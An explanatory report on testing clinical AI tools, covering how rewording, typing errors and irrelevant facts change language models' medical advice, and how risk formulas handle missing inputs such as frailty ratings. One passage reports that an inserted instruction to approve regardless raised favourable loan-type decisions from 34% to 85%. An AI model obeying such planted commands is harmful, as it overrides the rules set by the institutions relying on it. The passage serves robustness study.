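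Unlike the formula, the model may also give different answers to identical text. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A hospital that runs the original note once and the rewrite once will blame the wording for some changes that would have happened anyway.

### A test procedure

The hospital could proceed like this:

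1. Draw a random sample of real notes, and fix the model version, instructions and temperature that staff will use.
2. Run each unchanged note at least twice, in separate sessions, and count how often the advice differs. This is the run-to-run flip rate.
3. Rewrite each note in ways that occur in practice, such as another nurse's style, abbreviations, typing errors or stray line breaks.
4. Ask two clinicians to compare each rewrite with its original, without seeing the model's advice. Set aside any pair in which either of them finds a difference that could affect the decision.
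5. Run each remaining rewrite as often as the original.
6. Compare the advice on the original with the advice on the rewrite, and subtract the run-to-run flip rate.
7. Change an important fact in some notes and check that the advice responds.

Mixing in a few pairs that contain a real change will show whether the clinicians in step 4 are reading carefully. Step 7 catches a model that is stable only because it gives everyone the same answer. If the model replies in prose, someone also has to check the program that turns its replies into "visit" or "no visit", because a misread reply can look like a flip.

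The most realistic rewrites come from two nurses who each write a note about the same patient, as in the double-rating study. Their notes will differ in content as well as style. For example, one may record a fall that the other leaves out. The clinicians in step 4 can separate the two kinds of difference, and the hospital should report the flips for each, because a fall left out of a note matters to patients at least as much as an unusual style does.

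### A worked example

Suppose 400 notes pass the clinicians' check, and the hospital runs each note twice in its original form and twice in its rewritten form.

| Comparison | Notes with different advice | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the original | 24 | 6% |
| Two runs of the rewrite | 32 | 8% |
| First run of the original and first run of the rewrite | 48 | 12% |

The average run-to-run flip rate is 7%, so the rewording accounts for 5 of the 12 percentage points. With 400 notes, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would be roughly 2 to 8 points. The supplier needs the 5-point figure to judge how the model handles wording. The hospital should set its limit on the full 12%, because a patient who misses a visit is affected the same way whether the cause was the model's random choice of words or a nurse's style.

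The direction of the changes also matters. If the model stopped recommending a visit for 33 of the 48 patients and started recommending one for the other 15, the rewording reduced the share of patients advised to have a visit by 4.5 percentage points.

A little algebra shows why the hospital should repeat the rewrites as well as the originals. Let *p* be the chance that one run on a patient's original note leads to a visit, and *q* the chance for the rewrite. As with two nurses' ratings, two runs of the original disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For one run of each version,

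flip rate between original and rewrite = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

Subtracting the average of the two run-to-run rates from this rate leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero only if the rewording has no effect on that patient's chances.

| Chance of a visit, original → rewrite | Two runs of the original differ | Two runs of the rewrite differ | Original and rewrite differ | Excess over the average run-to-run rate |
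|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% → 30% | 42% | 42% | 42% | 0 points |
| 30% → 10% | 42% | 18% | 34% | 4 points |
| 30% → 70% | 42% | 42% | 58% | 16 points |

In the second row, the rewording cut the patient's chance of a visit by two thirds, but subtracting only the original's rate would give 34 − 42 = −8 points, as if the rewording had made the advice more stable. The excess squares the change in the chance of a visit, which makes moderate effects look small, so the hospital should report the average change next to it. Two runs per version are enough to estimate these figures for the whole sample, but for a single note, even 20 runs leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

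### Rewritten patient messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, presented in June 2025, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues ran a test of this kind on messages from patients. They used 61 invented cancer cases, each with a question to the oncologist, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They changed the messages in nine ways. A language model swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hedges such as "maybe", or added "colourful" language such as "wow" and "really". Simple scripts made the other five changes, which included typing errors at 3% of positions and extra spaces or line breaks at 1.5%.

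GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each version three times. A program recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource. The table gives the increase in changed advice, in percentage points averaged over the four models, for six of the nine changes.

| Change to the message | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or other resource |
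|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra whitespace | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

These figures already allow for run-to-run variation. The researchers ran the unchanged messages repeatedly, measured how often the advice changed, and subtracted that rate. The 6.4 for whitespace therefore means that the advice changed 6.4 percentage points more often than it did when identical text was rerun. They subtracted only the rate for the unchanged messages, which can distort the result for messages on which the model was undecided.

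A further test at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable word, is hard to interpret. The appendix text is based on the assumption that identical messages always get identical advice, and gives 24% as the share of recommendations that changed after rewriting. But the table beside it also lists 24% for the unchanged messages, and only 24.6% for messages with added whitespace.

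Colourful language produced 6.5 points more switches from advising care to advising self-management, so the changes did not simply cancel out. Gourabathina and colleagues also had clinicians' answers for most of the cases. Measured against those answers, errors in which a model newly told someone who needed care to manage at home rose by 5.9 points with colourful language, although overall accuracy did not change. With added whitespace, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

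The nine changes may not all have preserved the meaning. The researchers checked the machine-made rewrites by hand and removed conditions that affect only one sex, such as ovarian and prostate cancer, but sex can matter in other conditions too. In one of the paper's example posts, a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters asks when she would need medicine to prevent a stroke, and a widely used score for that decision has counted female sex as a risk factor. The whitespace result is more convincing evidence of a fault, because a stray line break gives a doctor no reason to treat a patient differently.

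### Models compared with human readers

Wording affects people's judgments too, so a hospital replacing human judgment with a model needs to know whether it affects the model more. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) contains 800 texts based on 200 cases. Half the cases appear in five versions: the original, two with altered gender, one with uncertain language and one with colourful language. The other half appear as an ordinary written case, a conversation between an AI doctor and an AI patient, and a machine-made summary of that conversation. Three people answered the same three questions about each text, giving 7,200 human answers. Four models also answered the questions.

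The study concludes from mutual information that models were more sensitive than people to gender and style. Mutual information measures how well the answer to the original predicts the answer to the rewrite, but it also depends on how varied the answers are. The models almost never recommended managing at home, while the human readers did so about 37 percentage points more often on average.

Suppose a model recommends self-management for 2% of cases and never changes its answer. Its mutual information is 0.14 bits. A reader who recommends it for 40% of cases and changes 20% of the answers scores 0.26 bits, and so looks more stable than the model. The same problem affects the question about tests, which the models recommended for nearly everyone. The finding may still be right, but flip rates above a repeat-run baseline would be better evidence for it.

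The human readers, 36 medical students, reacted more than the models did to the conversations and summaries. Given a summary instead of the original case, the students recommended self-management over 30% more often and allocated about 20% fewer resources, while the models' average advice barely changed. Agreement among the students was low, with a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, and none of them saw two versions of the same case, so some of the changes between versions are disagreements between students. But random disagreement would not shift the advice so consistently in one direction.

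Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have left out or played down clinical details. If so, the students were right to respond, and the models' steadiness is no advantage. The models were also steady partly because they gave nearly everybody the same answer. A hospital that plans to have a model summarise notes for its nurses should therefore test both whether the summaries read well and whether they change the nurses' decisions.

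### Emotional stories in decisions governed by rules

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found that wording had almost no effect on models' answers in a different kind of task. They wrote nine cases about loans, grade appeals and emergency triage, each with explicit rules and a clear right answer. In one, an applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rule requires 680. One version adds a vivid story of hardship, and another adds a passage of similar length about something unrelated. Eight models answered each version 20 times at a temperature of 0.7.

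The emotional stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). Only 2.9% of 6,734 matched pairs of answers differed, split almost evenly between the two directions, so few changes cancelled out in this net figure. Chun and Elkins attribute the differences to chance variation between runs. That is plausible, and comparing two runs of the neutral version would test it directly.

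When the researchers changed the deciding fact, for instance by raising the credit score to 700, the models responded correctly 82% of the time, so they were not merely repeating a fixed answer. They were correct 97% to 100% of the time on the loan and triage cases the researchers checked, but 44% and 55% of the time on two of the grade appeals, which depended on the quality of the student's documents.

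The contrast with the patient messages is most likely due to the task. A story can have little effect on a comparison of 672 with 680, whereas "Should this patient manage at home?" has no explicit threshold and many reasonable answers. A small effect from the wording can then change the answer, just as a one-point error matters most for patients near the hospital's cut-off. When Chun and Elkins tried three cases that called for judgment, the net change was still small, at 2.3 points. The change was 8.2 points in the case that asked whether a student had made "substantial progress", but the confidence interval ran from −1.5 to 17.9.

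The type of change also differs. Chun and Elkins added a story beside unchanged facts, while the patient-message study rewrote the message that contained the facts. Chun and Elkins also tested newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which might explain part of the gap. Newer models can't explain all of it, because Llama-3-8B appeared in both studies and its net change under emotional stories was 0.0 points.

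A smaller pilot with stories designed to be more persuasive also found little net change (0.6 points), but reported that 43% of paired answers differed. A third of the nine cases should get a favourable decision, so pairing answers at random, regardless of case, would make about 44% of pairs differ. The 43% may therefore come from how the answers were paired rather than from unstable models. Until someone resolves this, the 2.9% from the main experiment is the better estimate.

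The models' resistance to stories also did not extend to commands. When the researchers inserted an instruction to approve regardless, the rate of favourable decisions rose from 34% to 85%, although Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions hardly changed. They placed the command ahead of the model's own instructions, where an applicant could not normally write, but the result shows that robustness to one kind of text does not guarantee robustness to another.

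### Irrelevant facts and damaged text

Real records contain many details that are irrelevant to the decision. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four models to score the hospitalisation risk of 50 invented psychiatric patients. Each profile began with 15 relevant facts, and the researchers added up to 50 irrelevant ones, five at a time. They used four styles of instruction and repeated every combination five times, for a total of 44,000 runs.

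In the paper's table, the change in the score grew significantly with the number of added facts in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, at the 5% level. The abstract, however, reports a significant increase in instability across all models and prompts. GPT-4o mini showed the effect under all four prompts, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed it under only one.

Run-to-run variation may account for part of the effect. The study averages five scores for the short profile and five for the longer one, then takes the absolute difference. The two averages would differ even if the added facts had no influence. If single scores for the same profile vary with an SD of 4 points, the absolute difference will be about 2 points on average. This could also explain why the first five added facts caused the largest jump in every model, since that step is the first to include random variation. A second set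 of five runs on the short profile would have measured how much the averages differ by chance.

Some of the added facts were probably relevant. A psychiatrist might well consider relationship status, exercise and religion, which were listed alongside eye colour and a preference for chocolate. When the models listed their reasons, one answer added 0.5 to the score for having a driving licence and another subtracted 0.2 for donating blood. Panda and colleagues caution that these stated weights may not match what determined the score. Even so, a nurse who reads such an explanation has good reason to question the advice.

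Damaged text has had a milder effect in some tests. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) compared a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older type of language model for medical text. The models classified the sentiment of tweets, sorted medical abstracts by disease and answered questions about medical notes. The input had typing errors, missing words, or words replaced by others that sound alike. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 comparisons, and fell by more than half in 15.

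Each of these 270 comparisons covers one combination of model, task, type of damage and performance measure, so they don't show how many individual answers changed. The damage was also heavy. Typing errors affected 10% to 50% of the text, whereas Joshi cites research in which about 14% of health searches contained any typing error.

Of the types of damage tested, including typing errors and sound-alikes, removed words did the most harm and caused all four of the worst falls. This makes sense, because a reader can often recover "diabetes" from "diabtes" but not from a gap.

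Some of the improvements in score occurred because the model lost information that a doctor would want it to use. For example, one abstract about gallbladder cancer was labelled a digestive disease in the answer key, but the model classified it as a tumour. After the researchers damaged words such as "cancer" and "carcinoma", the model gave the expected answer.

### Incomplete descriptions from lay users

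Members of the public often don't know which facts matter, so they leave out some that a professional would include. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, language models named the relevant conditions in about 95% of cases when given the case descriptions directly, but members of the public who used the models named them in about 34%.

The gap of about 60 points is far larger than the effect of whitespace or tone in the other studies. Missing facts may not explain all of it, because users also have to recognise the right suggestion in the model's reply and act on it. Whatever the cause, a supplier's test on complete, professionally written cases is weak evidence of how well a tool will work when patients use it themselves. A hospital buying such a tool should test it with people like its own patients.

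### How current the evidence is

The two studies of rewritten messages used GPT-4 and models from the Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med families. Chun and Elkins tested newer models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Panda and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026, the most recent model in any of this work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to all their models in these studies.

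Newer models may handle typing errors and stray spaces better, but someone would have to repeat the tests to find out. They don't necessarily react less to irrelevant facts, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 still reacted to them under two of the four prompts. The hospital should test the exact version it will use and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes it. It should keep the original notes, the rewrites and the clinicians' judgments so that repeating the test takes little more than computing time.

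### Asking for missing facts

A model that detects missing information could request it before giving advice. The instructions in the patient-message study told models to state what else they needed if the information was insufficient, but their advice still changed with the wording of the messages.

The same study also tested conversations in which an AI doctor questioned an AI patient, one question at a time. The rewritten cases lowered diagnostic accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points in these conversations and 7.5 points when the model read the case directly, so questioning did not reduce the harm from changes in wording. Questioning may still help with missing facts, which this test did not cover. The AI patient answered every question from the full case description, while a real patient may misunderstand a question or not know the answer.

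The hospital can test this remedy by deleting one important fact, such as a recent fall, from each note in a set. It should count how often the model asks for that fact, how often it gives confident advice without it, and how often it asks about irrelevant details. A model that asks ten questions about every patient will find most of the gaps, but busy nurses will soon stop answering carefully.

### Structured intake

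A form with fixed questions reduces both missing facts and variation in wording. The nurse could record falls, help at home and walking ability in separate fields, and the model would receive the same layout for every patient. In Chun and Elkins's cases, separating the emotional story from the facts made little difference. When they moved the story from a separate block into the list of facts, the effect was 2.3 percentage points, which was within the range of chance. But even the harder version kept the story in its own labelled field, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when facts and feelings are mixed in one paragraph.

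The psychiatric profiles consisted entirely of labelled facts, and several models still reacted to the irrelevant ones, so structuring the input is not enough on its own. A form should leave out details that have no bearing on the decision, because this is more reliable than any instruction to the model to ignore them. The form will also miss information that its designers did not think of, so the nurse needs a free-text box and someone needs to read it.

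The hospital could also limit the language model to extracting facts from the note, have a nurse confirm them, and pass them to its existing formula. The final calculation would then be the same on every run, and the nurse could see which facts the formula used. But her frailty rating would be as noisy as before, and the hospital would have to test the extraction step for errors.

### Repeated sampling

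Running the model several times and taking the majority answer reduces run-to-run variation. If the model advises a visit in 30% of single runs, two runs disagree 42% of the time. The majority answer from five runs advises a visit 16% of the time, so two majority answers disagree 27% of the time. Voting doesn't reduce disagreement, with any number of runs, when a single run has exactly a 50% chance of advising a visit.

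Voting also doesn't remove the effect of wording, and it can make that effect stronger. Suppose a rewrite raises the chance that the model recommends a visit from 30% to 70%. Single runs on the two versions disagree 58% of the time, but majority votes of five runs disagree 73% of the time, because voting makes the more likely answer to each version even more likely. The effect is greatest at a temperature of zero, where a model giving a one-word answer would always choose "no visit" for the original and "visit" for the rewrite. The run-to-run flip rate would then be zero, which a supplier could present as proof of stability.

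A better way to handle differences in wording is to run the model on several versions of the same note and combine the answers. Joshi suggests something similar but did not test it. For the patient in this example, half the runs would advise a visit and half would not. A vote could not reliably settle this case, but the even split would correctly show that the model has no firm basis for either answer. The extra versions must keep the facts intact. If another language model writes them and leaves out a fall from one of them, the vote will include advice based on an incomplete note.

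### Instructions to ignore irrelevant details

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore anything irrelevant to the decision. Chun and Elkins compared an explicit instruction to ignore the emotional story, a milder instruction to rely on the facts and rules, and no instruction about the story. Under these conditions, the story changed favourable decisions by a net −0.4, −1.1 and +1.0 percentage points respectively, all within the range of chance. The stories had almost no effect even without an instruction, so there was nothing for an instruction to correct, and the results don't show whether one would work on patient messages where wording does matter.

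The style of the prompt alone can affect how stable a model's scores are. In the psychiatric study, a prompt that asked for the judgment of a clinical expert gave the most stable scores on average, and one that asked for formal, logical reasoning gave the least stable. Panda and colleagues suggest that the logical prompt may have led the models to assign a number to every fact, even trivial ones. The pattern varied between models, so a prompt that makes one model's scores more stable may not do the same for the model that replaces it.

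Telling a model to ignore emotion can also make it ignore useful information. A patient who writes that she is terrified of going home alone may be telling the hospital that nobody will be there to help her. The hospital should test any such instruction on two sets of notes, one where the extra details are irrelevant and one where they include a fact that should change the advice.

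## Handling inputs that are missing when the advice is needed

A patient with two admissions last year is about to go home, but her form has no frailty rating, and the visiting team will plan its visits that evening. The formula needs a rating, so the hospital has to decide in advance how the tool should treat a blank. Otherwise the advice will depend on how a programmer happened to store empty fields. If the tool reads the blank as zero, it calculates a risk of 4.7% and recommends no visit. A database fault that returned zeros also affected a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

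### Why values are missing

Statisticians classify gaps by what makes them likely. If a porter loses some of the forms, the ratings are "missing completely at random", because the loss has nothing to do with the patients. If nurses skip the rating more often for patients with no admissions, and for no other reason, the ratings are "missing at random". The name is misleading, because these gaps follow a pattern, though one that depends only on recorded facts. If nurses skip patients who look too frail to interview, the ratings are "missing not at random", because the chance of a gap depends on the missing rating itself. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, give the example of a survey that asks for age and income. Older people may be less willing to state their income, a pattern that age explains. Rich people may also be less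 willing, but only the missing incomes could reveal that.

The hospital can check whether blanks are more common among patients with few admissions or on certain shifts, but its records can't show whether the missing ratings would have been high or low. To find out, it could pick some blank forms at random each day and send a nurse to rate those patients before they leave.

Inputs missing at the time of use pose a different problem from gaps in training data. A developer has thousands of records and knows which patients were readmitted, so she can leave out the incomplete records or use the readmissions to help estimate the missing ratings. The hospital has one patient, doesn't know her outcome and can't leave her out without denying her advice. Much of the standard guidance on missing data is also meant for researchers who want an accurate coefficient, whereas the hospital needs an accurate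 prediction.

### Asking for the rating or withholding the score

The best remedy is usually to ask the nurse for the missing rating while the patient is still on the ward. Under the earlier assumption about the benefit of visits, a hospital without ratings should visit everyone with two admissions, because their average risk is above the 20% cut-off. Ratings would put 31% of these patients below the cut-off, and the hospital would save the wasted part of their visits. The average saving per patient with two admissions and a missing rating is about 10% of a visit, compared with the 1.5% that a second rating recovers. If a visit takes two hours including travel, 10% is equivalent to 12 minutes of a nurse's time.

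For patients with one admission, whose risk without a rating is close to the cut-off, the rating is worth about 22% of the price of a visit. For patients with six admissions, it is worth nothing, because they get a visit whatever the rating. The software could therefore require a rating only when it could change the advice.

If a field is compulsory, a nurse who has had no chance to assess the patient may enter an arbitrary value such as 5 to get past the screen, which replaces a visible gap with an error that nobody can detect. The form should offer "could not assess" with a short list of reasons, so the hospital can also learn why values are missing. Asking for missing information works only if someone knows which facts are missing, and lay users who describe their own symptoms often don't.

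Withholding the score makes sense where wrong advice would do lasting harm and a competent person can decide without it. But patients without a score often get the default, which here is no visit. If nurses tend to skip the frailest patients, withholding their scores would deny visits to the people who need them most. A hospital that withholds scores should name the person who decides instead.

### Filling in a single value

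Imputation means filling in a missing input with an estimated value. The simplest estimate is the average, which here is a rating of 5. That rating puts our patient's risk at 26.9%, so the patient gets a visit.

Josse and colleagues show that filling in the average can be sound for prediction, although textbooks warn against it because it distorts the spread of the data and the estimated coefficients. If developers fill the gaps with a constant before training, and the gaps carry no information about the outcome, a sufficiently flexible model's predictions will approach the best possible as its training data grow without limit. Such a model can learn that a rating of exactly the filled-in value usually means a blank. The hospital's formula is too simple to learn this, and treats a filled-in 5 like a real one.

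An equation fitted to complete records can often estimate the missing rating better by using the patient's other inputs. Statisticians call this regression imputation or deterministic imputation. The running example assumes that frailty does not depend on admissions, so the equation still predicts a rating of 5 for our patient. If patients with two admissions were frailer, with an average rating of 6, the equation would fill in 6 and the risk would be 35.4%.

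Regression imputation is easy to use at the bedside because the software has to store only the equations. Its weakness is that the formula then uses the estimated value as if it had been measured.

### Averaging the risk over plausible values

The software can average the risk over every rating the patient might have received, giving more weight to likelier ratings, instead of choosing a single rating. Ratings in this group have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, which gives an average risk of 29.3%.

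This is higher than the 26.9% for an average rating because the risk does not rise in a straight line. Raising the rating from 5 to 7 adds 18 percentage points, while lowering it from 5 to 3 subtracts only 13. Above a risk of 50%, the curve bends the other way, so averaging lowers the figure.

| Admissions last year | Blank read as zero | Average rating of 5 filled in | Risk averaged over ratings |
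|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 18.2% | 20.9% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 6 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 70.7% |

For a patient with one admission, averaging leads to a recommended visit, but filling in a 5 does not. If the assumptions hold, averaging is right here, since about 21% of such patients would be readmitted.

The average risk of 29% doesn't show how uncertain our patient's risk is without a frailty rating. The middle 95% of ratings run from about 1 to 9, which for her correspond to risks from 7% to 64%. If a nurse rated patients like her, the visit recommended at the average risk would no longer be recommended for 31% of them. That is more than the 20% for whom a second nurse's rating would change the advice. The screen should therefore show the range beside the 29% and say that the frailty rating is missing.

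Josse and colleagues prove that a model built for complete records can make the best possible predictions from incomplete ones in this way, if the plausible values come from the right distribution. That is hard to guarantee when values are missing not at random. If the patients with blanks would have averaged 7 rather than 5, the right figure for two admissions would be about 46%.

Multiple imputation is a version of this method that draws several plausible values at random. It usually requires access to the development data, as Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. The standard approach adds the new patient to those data and refits the models, so the hospital would have to store other people's records securely and wait for the result. With only one missing input, as here, a short table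 of ratings and their frequencies serves the same purpose.

The extra effort of multiple imputation may bring little benefit. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues, 2022) compared it with regression imputation in 864 simulated settings. When the tool had to accept missing inputs at the time of use, regression imputation sometimes did marginally better. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide, cites this research but adds that multiple imputation tends to give more consistent results.

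### Learning from the gap itself

All these methods try to make up for the missing rating, but sometimes the gap is itself a clue. This is called informative missingness. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) describes a model that predicts serious brain injury partly from whether a patient takes blood-thinning drugs. A patient with this injury may be unable to say what she takes, so a blank is evidence of the injury.

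There are then two different risks that a tool could report for our patient:

- the risk of readmission given two admissions
- the risk of readmission given two admissions and a blank rating

The averaging method is meant to estimate the risk given two admissions alone. Catoire and colleagues show that, with enough data, a model can learn the risk that also takes into account that a value is missing, whatever the reason it is missing. The risk that ignores this information may be impossible to estimate when values are missing not at random. This explains why methods that give biased coefficients can still predict well.

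The simplest way to use the clue is to add a missing indicator, an extra input that equals 1 when the rating is blank and 0 otherwise. The model learns a weight for it. Suppose that nurses at the developers' hospital left the line blank for patients who were obviously well, and that only 12% of those with two admissions were readmitted. For such a patient, the software would fill in a 5 and the indicator would subtract about 1 from the log-odds. The predicted risk would be 11.9%, so the software would not recommend a visit.

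Developers can also fit a separate model for each pattern of missing inputs. The hospital would need four: one with both inputs, one with frailty only, one with admissions only, and one with neither, which gives everybody the same risk. Each model learns from past patients with the same inputs missing. The approach is transparent and doesn't require guessing the missing value. However, the number of patterns doubles with every input, so ten inputs could need 1,024 models, and many would have too few patients to learn from.

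Decision trees can handle missing values directly. A tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether frailty is above 5. Josse and colleagues recommend a method called "missing incorporated in attribute". At each question, it tries sending all patients with missing values down one branch, sending them all down the other, or separating them from everyone else, and it keeps whichever option predicts best. This works whether or not the missingness is informative, but if an input is never missing in the training data, the tree can't learn what to do when it is missing later.

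### The curse of knowing

All three methods depend on values being missing for the same reasons as when the developers collected their data. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, calls the danger that these reasons will change the "curse of knowing". A general practitioner may not measure cholesterol in a patient who seems to have a low risk of heart disease, so a model can learn to treat a missing measurement as a sign of low risk. Once doctors know that the model uses cholesterol, they may start measuring it in more patients, which would change the risk that a missing measurement indicates. Groenwold also cites research showing that the time at which a common laboratory test was requested often predicted death within three years better than the result did.

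He showed the effect with 20,000 simulated patients. One input was missing for about half of them, mostly lower-risk patients, and partly for unrecorded reasons. He fitted a model with an indicator and applied it to 20,000 new patients under four conditions.

| Gaps when the model is in use | AUC | Average error in the predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as in development | 0.699 | 0.4 points too low |
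| None, because doctors measure everybody | 0.663 | 10.4 points too high |
| Half the values, purely by chance | 0.541 | 2.4 points too low |
| All values | 0.500 | 15.1 points too low |

With the original pattern of gaps, the model with a missing-data indicator did better than a model with complete data, whose AUC was 0.663, because the gaps carried information about the patients that the input did not. When doctors measured everybody, the model with the indicator ranked patients as well as the one with complete data, but its predicted risks were far too high because it had learned what a measurement meant among patients whom doctors had chosen to measure.

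Multiple imputation appeared much safer, with an AUC of 0.663 when half the values were missing by chance. That figure is too optimistic for practice because the simulation used the outcome to help fill in the missing values, and a new patient's outcome is unknown when the advice is needed. Groenwold warns against basing general recommendations on one set of artificial data.

The hospital could meet the same problem even if no nurse learns how the tool works. Suppose it buys the tool whose indicator subtracts 1 for a blank, but its own blanks come from busy night shifts and are unrelated to frailty. The tool then reports 11.9% for patients whose risk is about 29%, so none of them gets a visit, although each visit would be worth nearly 1.5 times its cost. If nurses learn that a blank lowers the score, they may also start guessing ratings for patients they worry about.

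Groenwold suggests that a system that works in the background may preserve the original pattern of missing values because staff may not know which inputs it uses, whereas a printed score chart shows them every input. However, nurses who don't know what a score depends on can't notice when an input is wrong. It is better to use a missingness indicator only where the reason a value is missing is unlikely to change, and to track the share of missing values after launch.

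The benefits of indicators are also uncertain. Sisk and colleagues found that indicators improved predictions in some cases but did harm when the gaps depended on the outcome. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (Ehrig, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent work on data from a single point in time found minimal benefit. The harm Sisk and colleagues found seems to conflict with the theoretical result that a model can learn from any kind of gap. The reason may be that this result requires developers and users to treat gaps in the same way, while Sisk and colleagues also simulated models whose treatment of gaps changed between development and use.

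### One method from development to use

A supplier's performance figures apply to the hospital only if the supplier handled missing values the same way the hospital will. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) studied this with 600 simulated scenarios in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*. They varied why values were missing and what share were missing, and combined different methods of handling them at each stage.

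If the tool will refuse to run without complete inputs, Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend developing and testing it on complete data, or on data completed by multiple imputation with the outcome included. If it will accept missing inputs, developers should handle them the same way in development and testing as the tool will in practice. Testing a model with multiple imputation and then filling in averages in practice is common, but it gave misleading performance figures. The developers of QRISK, the British heart-risk calculator, used multiple imputation, but the calculator fills in average values when a patient's data are missing. Ideally, Tsvetanova and colleagues would have a separate model for each situation.

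This result is partly true by definition, because the study measured each test against one that used the same method as the planned use. The sizes of the other errors are more informative, and not all of them were large. When the researchers repeated the comparison on 6,600 patients who had lung surgery, testing with either regression or multiple imputation generally gave close to the right figures for a tool that would use the other, but testing with averages or with incomplete records left out did not.

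A developer can choose a method for each input by asking whether it will be missing in practice. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* sets out such a plan:

| Type of input | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A condition such as diabetes, with no entry in the record | Assume that the patient doesn't have it |
| A test result whose absence may be informative in use | Add a missing indicator |
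| An input that should always be available in use | Use multiple imputation for gaps in the development data |

Assuming that a patient with no diabetes entry doesn't have diabetes also treats a blank as zero. This is reasonable because doctors usually record diabetes when they find it, whereas nurses don't leave the frailty line blank to mean zero.

Developers with only one dataset have to build and test the model on the same patients, which makes it look better than it is. Mi and colleagues combine a standard correction for this with regression imputation:

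1. Draw a new sample from the original, incomplete records, allowing the same patient to appear more than once.
2. Fill the gaps with equations fitted to this sample, without using the outcome.
3. Fit the prediction model to the completed sample.
4. Measure how much better the model does on its own sample than on the original patients.
5. Repeat this 500 times and subtract the average difference from the performance of the model fitted to all the original patients.

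Filling the gaps before drawing the samples would leak information from the test patients into the model. Leaving out the outcome when filling them matters because a frailty rating that already reflects a readmission would make frailty look more predictive than it is. Multiple imputation, by contrast, has to include the outcome to give unbiased coefficients.

In an example based on breast cancer patients, the correction lowered the AUC only from 0.722 to 0.717. The method was much more useful when missing values were common. In simulations with 750 patients and six incomplete inputs, two of them missing for 60% of patients, leaving out incomplete records made it impossible to fit the model in 57.7% of datasets. Imputation still gave performance estimates with relatively little bias.

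In all the simulations, whether a value was missing depended only on known values, and Mi and colleagues warn that the method may be biased otherwise. Their worked example also departs slightly from their own principle because it fills in the original patients' missing values using the whole dataset before testing on them, so a little information still passes between the development and test data. Filling in those values with the equations from each new sample would be closer to how a new patient's missing values are handled.

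### CLL-TIM in Danish hospitals

A tool in use can have far more missing inputs than its developers expected. CLL-TIM predicts whether someone newly diagnosed with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a slow-growing blood cancer, will have a serious infection or need treatment within two years. It uses 84 variables and combines the predictions of 28 algorithms. In *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model*, Agius, Riis-Jensen and colleagues (2024) connected it to the electronic records of two Danish hospitals and studied 1,480 patients diagnosed from 2018 onwards.

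| Input | Missing in the development data | Missing in the hospitals' data |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical stage | 0% | 72% |
| IGHV mutation status, a genetic marker | 21% | 91% |
| FISH, a test for chromosome changes | 0% | 99.5% |
| ECOG status, a clinician's rating of daily functioning | 0.4% | 100% |

Doctors had written most of these values in the notes as text, which the software could not read. Staff had entered them by hand for the research database, but entering all of the tool's inputs this way takes nearly an hour per patient.

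CLL-TIM deals with gaps in three ways. Some inputs have an "unknown" category, and others count tests, with zero meaning that nobody did the test. Thirteen of the 28 algorithms accept missing laboratory results directly, and the others receive the median value instead. The algorithms also use different sets of inputs, so a gap that causes an error in one may not cause errors in the rest.

The tool averages the outputs of the 28 algorithms into a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.58 or more means high risk with high confidence, 0.28 or less means low risk with high confidence, and anything in between is a low-confidence prediction. The researchers set these limits to put 20% of a clinical trial's patients in the confident high-risk group and 30% in the confident low-risk group, so the limits do not guarantee any particular accuracy.

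They tested the tool on 1,099 of the patients, and only 25% received a confident prediction. The table covers confident predictions only.

| Data | Patients | High-risk predictions that were right | Patients with an infection or treatment whom the tool identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development database | 145 | 72% | 75% |
| Hospitals, stage and IGHV known | 31 | 94% | 85% |
| Hospitals, all gaps allowed | 276 | 58% | 79% |
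| Hospitals, all gaps allowed, upper limit raised to 0.65 | 233 | 62% | 68% |

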